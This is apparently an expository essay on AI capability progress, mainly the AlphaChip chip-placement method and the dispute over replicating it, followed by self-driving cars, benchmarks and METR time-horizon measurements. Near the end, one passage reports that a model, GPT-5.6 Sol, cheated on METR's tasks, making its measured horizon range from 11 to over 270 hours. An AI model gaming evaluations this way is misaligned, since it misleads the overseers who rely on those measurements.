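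Automatic methods had existed for decades. *Simulated annealing*, which dates from the 1980s, starts with some layout and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, where the cost is a number that measures how bad the layout is. It also keeps some changes that raise the cost, with probability

e^(−increase in cost / *t*)

where *t* is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At *t* = 0.0001, the program accepts an increase of 0.0001 about 37 per cent of the time. At *t* = 0.00001, it accepts the same increase only about once in 22,000 attempts. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape layouts that no single change can improve.

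Newer *analytical* methods calculate how to move many components at once. RePlAce, a program from the University of California San Diego, treats components as electric charges that repel one another, which spreads them out while the program shortens the wires. Methods like this suit standard cells better than macros. Groeneveld (2021) explains in *From Hard-Coded Heuristics to ML-Driven Optimization* that moving a tiny cell slightly has little effect, but moving a macro often has a big one because the pieces may no longer fit together.

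Mirhoseini and colleagues write that floorplanning "has defied automation" despite five decades of research. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as automation. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, had offered a program that places macros and standard cells together since 2019. That year a Broadcom engineer gave a talk about it called "Have They Finally Done It?". McLellan (2020), in *Innovus Mixed Placer*, a post on Cadence's own blog, describes only one example from the talk. The manual floorplan took more than two days of an engineer's time and a week of computing, while the program took less than four hours and produced a better layout.

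Automatic macro placement therefore existed before 2021, but it was not reliable enough to replace engineers. Groeneveld, who worked at the chip company Cerebras, considered cell placement solved but said that for macros, "Manual expert often wins".

### How Google's program places the macros

Mirhoseini and colleagues compare floorplanning to a game in which the pieces, the board and the conditions for winning change from chip to chip. Their program plays one game as follows:

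1. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid.
2. It takes the largest macro that it hasn't placed yet. Starting with the largest makes it less likely that a later macro won't fit.
3. A graph neural network summarises the netlist, the layout so far and the macro to be placed.
4. The policy network gives each grid position a probability. The program rules out positions where the macro would overlap another or make an area too dense, and chooses one of the rest at random according to these probabilities.
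5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has placed every macro.
6. A separate method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats the connections as springs that pull clusters together, and pushes overlapping clusters apart.
7. The program scores the layout and uses the score as the reward.

AlphaGo's networks could rely on a board that always had the same size. Netlists differ in how many components they have and how these connect, so Google used a *graph neural network*, which can handle any number of connected items. It describes each macro or cluster with a vector of 32 numbers, initially based on features such as its size and position. It then repeatedly updates these vectors:

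**e**ᵢⱼ = *f*(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ, *w*ᵢⱼ)

**v**ᵢ = the average of **e**ᵢⱼ over all components *j* connected to *i*

Here **v**ᵢ is the vector for component *i*, **e**ᵢⱼ is the vector for its connection to component *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is a weight for that connection and *f* is a small trained network. After one round, a macro's vector contains information about its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also contains information about their neighbours. The researchers think this may be why the policy tends to put macros that handle the same data close together.

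The reward for a complete layout is

*R* = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Wirelength is the total HPWL estimate, and congestion is the average for the most crowded tenth of the grid. For example, a layout with a wirelength of 0.100, a congestion of 1 and a density of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.115. A second layout with the same density, a shorter wirelength of 0.095 and a congestion of 2 gets −0.120, so the first has the higher reward.

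The reward leaves out timing and power because training needs tens of thousands of layouts, and the commercial software that measures these properly is far too slow for that. The researchers chose wirelength partly because shorter wires tend to go with better timing and lower power, but a layout can score better on the reward and still make a worse chip.

The program is trained with PPO, the algorithm also used to train Falco and Swift. A value network estimates the final reward from a partial layout. If the finished layout's reward is higher than the estimate, training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

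The program gets no reward until it has placed the last macro. If a layout of 200 macros turns out badly, the reward is a single number that gives little indication of which placements caused the problem. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing many training examples because of this. A later system, described by Chiang, Chiang and colleagues in *Mixed-Size Placement Prototyping Based on Reinforcement Learning with Semi-Concurrent Optimization* (2025), starts with all the blocks on the chip and moves them repeatedly, so it can get a reward after every move.

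### Learning from earlier blocks

Simulated annealing and RePlAce start from scratch on every block, whereas Google wanted its program to improve with practice. The researchers first trained the graph network to predict the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts of five blocks from TPUs, Google's neural-network chips. They then made this network part of the policy, so the policy started with some ability to tell good layouts from bad.

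Google then trained the policy on up to 20 TPU blocks, a step called *pre-training*. The pre-trained policy could lay out a new block in less than a second. It could also be trained further on that block alone, which is called *fine-tuning*.

Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) report in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy learned to put the macros near the edges and leave space in the middle for standard cells, much as engineers had done by hand. A policy without pre-training took many hours to discover this arrangement.

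### Results on five blocks

The 2021 paper makes four main claims:

- The program produces layouts in under six hours.
- Its layouts are as good as or better than those of human experts.
- It improves with experience.
- Google used it to design a production chip.

The researchers tested the quality of the program's layouts on five TPU blocks that they had not used to pre-train the policy. Each block had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. The researchers compared the program's layouts with RePlAce's and with those that Google's engineers had produced for the previous TPU. For the program and RePlAce, they fixed the macros in place and used the same commercial software to place the standard cells and measure the result.

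They reported two measures of timing. If a signal has 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to arrive and takes 1,084, it is 84 picoseconds late. The *worst negative slack* is the longest such delay, and the *total negative slack* is the sum of all the delays.

Each entry below gives the result for Google's program, then the engineers, then RePlAce. Lower is better throughout.

| Block | Worst negative slack (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wire length (metres) |
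|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 / 374 | 23.3 / 47.6 / 233.7 | 3.59 / 3.74 / 3.70 | 51.29 / 51.12 / 52.14 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 / 97 | 170.0 / 98.1 / 6.6 | 3.13 / 3.56 / 3.52 | 59.11 / 62.92 / 61.07 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 / 193 | 2.2 / 0.2 / 3.9 | 1.38 / 1.42 / 1.36 | 20.80 / 20.74 / 18.84 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 / 11.2 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 28.50 / 29.16 / 27.37 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 / 156 | 141.0 / 97.2 / 254.6 | 3.28 / 3.23 / 3.24 | 36.59 / 37.99 / 31.83 |

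The paper also reports area and two measures of congestion, for a total of 35 comparisons with the engineers. The program did better in 20, worse in 14 and equally well in one.

Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing and congestion as requirements to meet, and area, power and wire length as quantities to minimise. On those three, the program did better in 10 of 15 comparisons and was less than 2 per cent worse in each of the other five. Its largest gains on all three were on Block 2, where it reduced area by 16 per cent and power by 12 per cent.

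The results support the claim that the layouts were comparable to the engineers'. The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that the layouts were "superior or comparable" in "all key metrics". This is hard to reconcile with their total negative slack, which was higher than that of the engineers' layouts on three of the five blocks and 73 per cent higher on Block 2.

The program had a lower worst negative slack than the engineers on all five blocks, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the two were equally good. But with seven independent measures, the program would have about a 20 per cent chance of beating the engineers on all five blocks on at least one measure, and the real measures may not be independent. To check how much luck affected training, the researchers repeated it eight times on Ariane, an open-source processor. The results hardly varied, but the researchers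 measured only the approximate score that the program was trying to minimise, not timing or power.

RePlAce's layouts had the shortest wires on three blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues considered those for Blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because they were too congested or their signals arrived too late. The team had not switched on RePlAce's option for improving timing, which might have helped, although their own program's reward did not include timing either.

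They also tested simulated annealing. They gave it 18 hours instead of six, tried 80 combinations of settings and random starting points, and kept the best results. Its layouts still had 14 per cent more estimated wirelength and 24 per cent more congestion on average than those from Google's method. Critics later argued that this was a weak version of simulated annealing.

The most important missing baseline is a commercial program for placing macros automatically, such as Cadence's. Without one, the results can't show whether Google's program was better than what other chip companies could already buy.

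### What "under six hours" includes

The six hours cover fine-tuning on a new block, using 16 graphics processors and 160 ordinary ones. The program often finished sooner, because it stopped when two hours had passed without much improvement.

Pre-training took another 48 hours on 20 graphics processors. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, says leaving this out is misleading because the older methods need no pre-training. Pre-training used ten times as much computing as fine-tuning on one block for the full six hours. If Google reused the policy on 20 new blocks, pre-training would add 50% to the computing for each, so the objection matters less the more often a company reuses the policy.

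The six hours also exclude the time commercial software then took to place the standard cells, which Groeneveld estimates at four to eight hours. Google's program was faster than people but slower than RePlAce, which needed less than an hour on a single ordinary processor.

The paper is also unclear about how long the engineers took. Its main text says they worked over several months, but a caption comparing two layouts of one block gives several weeks. Either period probably includes waiting for software and other delays, so it can't be compared directly with six hours of computing. The program could still have saved a lot of time, but the paper doesn't measure how many hours of engineers' work it replaced.

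### Experience and production use

Pre-training clearly helped, by the program's own measure of layout quality. On four TPU blocks and Ariane, 12 hours of fine-tuning a pre-trained policy scored better than 24 hours of training from scratch. On Ariane, the pre-trained policy converged on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than the one trained from scratch. Policies pre-trained on 20 blocks also did better on a new block than policies pre-trained on two or five.

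These tests used the approximate cost instead of measurements from commercial software. Cheng and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't show whether pre-training improved timing, power or area. Nearly all the practice blocks also came from TPUs. Their functions varied, but the tests can't show how well the experience would carry over to another company's chips.

The fourth claim is that Google used the program's layouts in a recent TPU, whose final design it sent for manufacturing. Few of the systems covered so far had reached that stage. For this chip, Google also ran simulated annealing on the finished layouts, partly because the program couldn't flip macros. This shortened the wires by about 1 per cent, and the whole process took eight hours on average. Another company then did the detailed wiring and the remaining work.

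The paper doesn't say how many of the chip's blocks used the program's layouts or whether the layouts made the finished chip better. Google's use of the layouts shows that they met its engineering requirements, but a company may use its own tool even when a better one exists. Google has since named the program AlphaChip and used it for later TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

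## Chip layout: the replication dispute and what is used now

Google has never released the TPU blocks it used to test its 2021 method, so outside researchers have had to test the method on other circuits, using Circuit Training, the code that Google published in January 2022. They and the method's developers have argued ever since about whether those tests were fair.

### The challenge inside Google

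The first critical study, "Stronger Baselines" (2022), came from a second group of Google researchers and some outside co-authors. It argued that Mirhoseini and colleagues had beaten a weak version of simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse. The 2021 version could swap, shift or mirror macros. The 2022 version could also move a macro somewhere else or shuffle several at once, and it started from a better layout.

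Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* reports that, with equal computing time, the improved annealing usually beat Google's program on the score that the program was trained to improve. The group tested 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from 2004. On the public circuits, Google's program lost by about 20 per cent in estimated wire length.

Google refused to let the group publish. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote a court declaration saying that an internal committee had found the study's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. They also say they gave the committee simple scripts that made their program do much better and beat the improved annealing. Outsiders can't check either side's results on the TPU blocks.

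In 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the study's authors. He sued for wrongful termination and alleged fraud in the research behind the 2021 paper. Goldie and colleagues deny it, and cite a Google investigator's statement that Chatterjee had admitted he had no evidence of fraud. No court is known to have upheld the allegation.

### The first outside test

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their students at the University of California San Diego published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They tested Google's Circuit Training program on three modern public designs: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group. Google had supplied two parts only in compiled form, so the team worked out what those parts did and rewrote them. Annealing, human designers and a commercial program from Cadence generally produced better layouts than Circuit Training.

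Goldie and colleagues object that this was not their method. The San Diego team had skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing a version of AlphaGo that has never seen a game of Go. It had also used 26 processes to collect practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They say training stopped too early, and that the circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while the TPU blocks used technology below 7 nanometres. (These numbers are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller ones are newer.)

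The team had a reasonable excuse for the first omission, because Google had not released a pre-trained model and its instructions said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

### Nature's review

Markov (2023) posted a first version of his critique in June 2023. In September, Nature's editors added a note to the 2021 paper warning readers that they were investigating concerns about its performance claims. Kahng retracted his favourable commentary on the paper.

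A year later the editors removed the note, and Goldie and colleagues published an addendum giving more detail about the method. They say that Nature's second review found entirely in their favour, and quote a private message from an editor saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Google DeepMind released a pre-trained AlphaChip model on the same day as the addendum. No retraction or further editorial notice is known to have followed.

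In an updated critique published in November 2024, Markov said the addendum had addressed none of the major concerns. He alleged cherry-picking and misreporting, which the authors deny. His article contains no new experiments and relies mainly on the two earlier studies. Nature's decision doesn't settle the technical question either, because a review can clear a paper of serious errors without showing that its method beats the alternatives.

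### A better version of annealing

The pre-trained model made a more direct test possible. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the San Diego team's updated assessment in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues had also strengthened the annealing program, which now works as follows:

1. It starts 80 searches. Half begin with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and half with the macros packed in from one corner.
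2. Each search repeatedly makes a random change. It swaps, shifts, moves or shuffles macros 24 per cent of the time each, and flips one the other 4 per cent.
3. It scores the result with the same kind of formula that AlphaChip uses as its reward, and decides whether to keep the change. The temperature falls from 0.005 to almost zero during the run.
4. After each tenth of the run, the program picks the eight best layouts and continues with ten copies of each.
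5. At the end, it returns the best layout it has found.

Researchers call step 4 "go with the winners", an idea from 1994. The program abandons poor searches and gives their computing time to better ones.

On Ariane, which has 133 macros, each search tries about 48 million changes, so the 80 searches together try about 3.8 billion. AlphaChip completes only about 100,000 layouts in Cheng and colleagues' training, but it is supposed to learn something from each layout that helps with the next.

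### The pre-trained model against its rivals

Cheng and colleagues trained Google's released model further on each circuit. They used 8 graphics processors, 256 processes to collect training data, and 400 rounds of training, twice the number Google suggested. Cadence's software then placed the standard cells, routed all the wires and measured the finished design. The 2021 paper reported measurements taken before detailed routing.

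The table shows the results in 7-nanometre technology. Each entry gives AlphaChip first, then annealing, Cadence's program and human experts. Lower is better throughout.

| Circuit | Macros | Wire length (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Hours to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.01 / 0.89 / 0.84 / 1.18 | 105 / 141 / 146 / 82 | 36 / 11 / 0.04 / under 12 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 8.88 / 7.27 / 6.10 / 6.52 | 1,449 / 425 / 240 / 357 | 58 / 10 / 0.65 / under 12 |
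| MemPool Group | 324 | 27.2 / 26.9 / 23.3 / 24.6 | 629 / 941 / 225 / 193 | 113 / 10 / 1.1 / under 12 |

The team repeated the comparison in 12- and 45-nanometre technology, which makes nine cases. This table counts how many of the nine each rival won against AlphaChip:

| Rival | Shorter wires | Less total negative slack | Lower power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 7 | 4 | 7, with 1 tie |
| Cadence's program | 9 | 6 | 8 |
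| Human experts | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Cheng and colleagues write that annealing won only three times on slack, a measure of timing, but the figures in their table show four wins. On either count, AlphaChip did slightly better than annealing on slack. The power used by AlphaChip's layouts was always within about 2 per cent of that used by annealing's, while layouts from Cadence's program used up to 8 per cent less power than AlphaChip's.

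The nine cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are only three circuits, each in three technologies. Timing also varies a lot by chance. When the team trained Google's program from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The average was 160, compared with 94 for ten runs of annealing, a difference just short of statistical significance. Wire length varies much less. The annealing layout with the most wire had 8 per cent less than the Google layout with the least.

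The same variation is a reason for caution about the 2021 results, in which Google's program beat the engineers' worst negative slack by 6 to 52 picoseconds on the five TPU blocks. In the San Diego team's nine runs, the standard deviation of that measure was about 30 picoseconds. The circuits were different, but a lead of 6 or 7 picoseconds from a single layout probably means little.

AlphaChip was also more expensive to run. At the cloud prices the team quotes, the 7-nanometre BlackParrot layout would cost about $1,900 with AlphaChip and $31 with annealing. The extra cost wouldn't matter to a company designing an advanced chip if AlphaChip's layout were better.

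### Which objections still stand

Experiments have now resolved the objection about pre-training for these public circuits, and both sides were partly right. Pre-training clearly helped on the larger circuits. It shortened the wires by 22 per cent on the 7-nanometre BlackParrot and produced a usable layout for MemPool Group, where training from scratch failed. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip usually did worse than the other methods.

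Google's released model was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, so a company with hundreds of its own old blocks might get more from pre-training than this test shows. Cheng and colleagues pre-trained their own model on altered copies of Ariane, and it did worse than Google's. They also found that pre-training sometimes failed, for example with five or more variants of MemPool Group, though it worked with three or four.

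The objection about computing power is now weak. The team still used half as many collecting processes and graphics processors as the 2021 paper, but it allowed much more time. A later paper by Google researchers had recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and reported that extra collecting processes mainly speed up training. The team also checked its setup on Google's public version of Ariane and got a better score than Google had published. Annealing still scored better than AlphaChip on that circuit, with 14 per cent less estimated wire.

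Using 7-nanometre circuits has largely answered the complaint about old technology, but the team made its full measurements on an academic imitation of a real manufacturing process. Google's version of Ariane uses a real process, but the public files lack the information needed to route the wires, so the team could only estimate their length.

According to the addendum, Google has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros. To test a circuit of that size, the team joined four copies of Google's Ariane, for a total of 532 macros. AlphaChip took 189 hours to lay it out. Annealing took 10 hours, and the estimated wire length of its layout was 12 per cent shorter.

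On another issue, the critics' own results favour Google. Google's engineers had used positions from commercial software to help group the standard cells into clusters, which the 2021 paper didn't mention. The 2023 assessment found that these positions improved some results by 7 to 10 per cent, so critics suspected the software was responsible for part of AlphaChip's success.

Goldie and colleagues replied with a test on one TPU block, where leaving out the positions made almost no difference. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM pointed out that the block was sparsely filled, so a bad layout would have been hard to produce. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test with the newer code on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and the layout made without the positions was no worse. Tests on two circuits can't rule out an effect on others, but the suspicion now has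 little support. Google should still have described the step in 2021.

The disagreement about AlphaChip's reward is harder to resolve. The reward depends on an approximate score, the *proxy cost*, which leaves out timing and power. Cheng and colleagues tested how well this score predicts the final result using the *Kendall rank correlation*. For every possible pair of layouts, one checks whether the layout with the better score also has the better final result, and calculates

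τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the score is useless as a guide. For 30 layouts of Ariane, τ was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. The proxy cost therefore picked the layout with the better timing in only about 55 per cent of pairs, hardly better than chance.

Goldie and colleagues replied to similar results from 2023 that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, since language models also learn from a noisy signal. They also objected that the team had tested only layouts with good scores. Narrowing the range does tend to lower a correlation, but designers need to choose among good layouts, so the score should work in that range. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip's proxy cost was much better than the human expert's (0.91 against 1.19), yet its layout had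 four times as much total negative slack as the human's.

Google could resolve the argument about withheld data by releasing its TPU blocks, but it has not. Goldie and colleagues say the code for their learning method is fully open and that another Google team reproduced the 2021 results. Outsiders still can't reproduce those results without the TPU blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone outside Google.

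Google hasn't released the blocks used for pre-training either, so Markov worries that they might have included some test circuits. If they included any of the public circuits, that would have helped AlphaChip in the San Diego tests, but it still mostly lost.

Goldie and colleagues say they asked the critics more than ten times for files from the 2023 tests and never got them. The critics have since published the data and code for their updated study, and outside researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

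### Google's unpublished test of commercial tools

Goldie and colleagues, however, report one result in AlphaChip's favor. In May 2020 Google compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer responsible ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program 13–4 with three ties, and the other 15–1 with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

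Hiding the source of the layouts was good practice, and equally good programs would rarely produce scores that lopsided. But Google hasn't published the layouts, the measurements or the settings of the commercial programs, and Goldie and colleagues say licence terms forbid public comparisons. Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google got better results from commercial tools before submitting the paper.

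Both results could be correct. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the ones it was trained on, or Google may have used the commercial programs less effectively than the San Diego team did. Goldie and colleagues also suggest that the commercial software in the 2023 tests was newer and might have built on their work. That can't explain the whole gap, because on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the 2019 version of Cadence's program produced wires 13 per cent shorter than AlphaChip's, though its timing was somewhat worse.

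### Interests on both sides

Nearly everyone in the dispute has had something to gain. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work, and Google sells access to the TPUs AlphaChip helped design. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company whose reputation rests largely on AlphaChip.

Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods Google claimed to have beaten. Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", one of the two studies his article assesses, and helped create the 2004 test circuits. According to Goldie and colleagues, he didn't disclose his part in the study or his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

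None of this shows that anyone's results are wrong, but it makes results that others can check more valuable. So far, the critics have published more of these.

### AlphaChip in Google's products

Google's strongest evidence is that it keeps using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list when Google sent the final designs for manufacturing and how many AlphaChip layouts each contained:

| Chip | Design sent for manufacturing | AlphaChip layouts |
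|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 | 25 |

Google also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for its Axion processors in March 2024. By Google's figures, repeated in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the wires were 3.2 per cent shorter than in human experts' layouts on the TPU v5e and 6.2 per cent shorter on Trillium. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has announced that it uses AlphaChip too, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

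Markov suggests that Google may be "dogfooding" (using its own product even when it is worse), perhaps on blocks that don't affect the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say it took a long time to persuade the TPU engineers to trust the layouts. Their reply, though limited, is convincing because engineers who had tried the program on one chip used more of its layouts on the next two, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had caused them trouble.

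Adoption is nevertheless much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Google hasn't said how the engineers chose which layouts to use. Suppose AlphaChip and the engineers are equally good on average, but the difference between their wire lengths on any one block has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If the team uses AlphaChip's layout whenever its wires are shorter, the wires on those blocks will be about 4 per cent shorter on average than the engineers'. Having a second method to choose from would still improve the chip, but annealing or a commercial program might do the same, and Google's figures compare AlphaChip only with people.

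### Placement tools in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now work on learning-based placement, but few of their papers measure finished chips. Cheng and colleagues note that for many reinforcement learning methods published since 2021, researchers report results only on old contest circuits and leave out the final timing and power. Markov describes a 2024 exception in which researchers in China compared seven placement techniques on 20 circuits, seven of which contained macros. The machine-learning techniques did worse on final quality than RePlAce and other optimisation methods.

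Some newer systems combine the two approaches. Circuit Training can now use DREAMPlace, a relative of RePlAce that runs on graphics processors, to place the clusters of standard cells. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, a student project by Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg for a Stanford course, started with RePlAce's layout and trained a program to improve it through chains of moves. The resulting layouts had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce's on 16 of 17 circuits. The project didn't measure finished chips, but starting from a good layout avoids one of AlphaChip's main handicaps, having to place the macros one at a time on an empty block.

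Goldie and Mirhoseini want to automate much more than placement. They launched their company, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), in December 2025 with $35 million from investors at a valuation of $750 million. Within months it had raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Nvidia.

According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Ricursive lays out a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. In principle, this could find arrangements that block-by-block design rules out, but there are also far more possible layouts. Goldie said that designing a chip in a week instead of a year or two would make chips worth producing for much smaller markets. Ricursive also plans to use language models for the rest of the design process, up to the final checks, according to LeBigData's *Ricursive lève 335 M$ et atteint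 4 milliards de valorisation*.

Ricursive has released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model behind its platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports only its scores on programming tests, which don't show whether it can lay out a good chip. Ricursive isn't known to have published a comparison of its finished layouts with those from Cadence's or Synopsys's current software. Publishing one on public circuits, with the final timing, power and wire length, could avoid a repeat of the AlphaChip dispute.

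## How fast capabilities have spread across tasks

The usual list gives each of the four cases one date, but that date depends on which event the list's author chose. Air combat could just as well be dated to 2016, when a program beat an experienced pilot in a simulator, four years before the AlphaDogfight final. A single date also leaves out the earlier work. Hsu started designing his first chess chip in 1985, twelve years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

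Writers choose their examples in hindsight, and recent successes come to mind more easily than old ones. Suppose AI had one big success every year, and the chance that a writer in 2022 mentioned a success halved for every five years of its age. On average, the writer's list would contain 16 times as many successes from 2018–2022 as from 1998–2002, even though the rate of success never changed.

Such a list also leaves out failures and delays, so measuring a rate requires choosing the tasks first and then counting how many of them AI can do at each date. In 2005, driving a car would have been an obvious task to include.

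### Self-driving cars, 2005–2026

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles along a 142-mile desert route, and none got further than about 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The fastest, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. Two years later, six vehicles completed a course through a mock town with traffic.

Many people thought a commercial service would soon follow, but these three predictions were wrong. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

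Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win. It has grown much faster since. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities after launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that in late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week.

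The best figures on robotaxi use come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was a record, but Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. California has roughly 27 million licensed drivers, so robotaxis still provide a small share of its car journeys.

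The desert race had no pedestrians, and a mistake cost a team only the race. A taxi has to cope with rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and it has to be extremely reliable. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company whose cars had killed nobody would need to drive

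(ln 20) / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

Even an accurate list of AI successes can mislead readers about how soon a technology will be in practical use. A car drove itself 132 miles in 2005, but driverless taxis were still about 15 years away.

### How long benchmarks last

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One simple measure of speed is how long AI takes to beat the human score on a new benchmark:

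| Benchmark | Came out | AI first beat the human baseline | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (transcribing phone calls) | Early 1990s | 2016 | Over 20 |
| ImageNet challenge (labelling photos) | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2016 | 2018 | Under 2 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 2018 | 2019 | About 1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2023 | 2024 | Under 1 |

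AI systems clearly reach the human level on new benchmarks sooner than they used to, but this exaggerates how much progress has sped up. Language systems were already fairly good by 2018, so they started closer to the human level on new tests than speech recognition systems had on Switchboard. The human baseline can also be weak. For ImageNet, it came mainly from one researcher, who practised the task and then labelled 1,500 images.

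Beating people on a test doesn't make a system useful either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. It adds that scores from different benchmarks can't be joined into one trend, because each benchmark measures something different.

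### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task that it can complete on its own in half of its attempts. METR's original tasks were mostly in software and research, and took people from one second to 16 hours.

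METR runs a model on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent mistakes on much shorter work.

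GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. By early 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least a 274-fold increase in three years, or a doubling every four and a half months or less. METR (2026) gives a similar doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

These numbers are imprecise. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) also gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval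 for the next version, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The intervals are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cheating also makes the horizons hard to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

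Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 were in the easier range. The trend therefore probably overstates progress just after GPT-4, but this criticism doesn't apply to later doublings.

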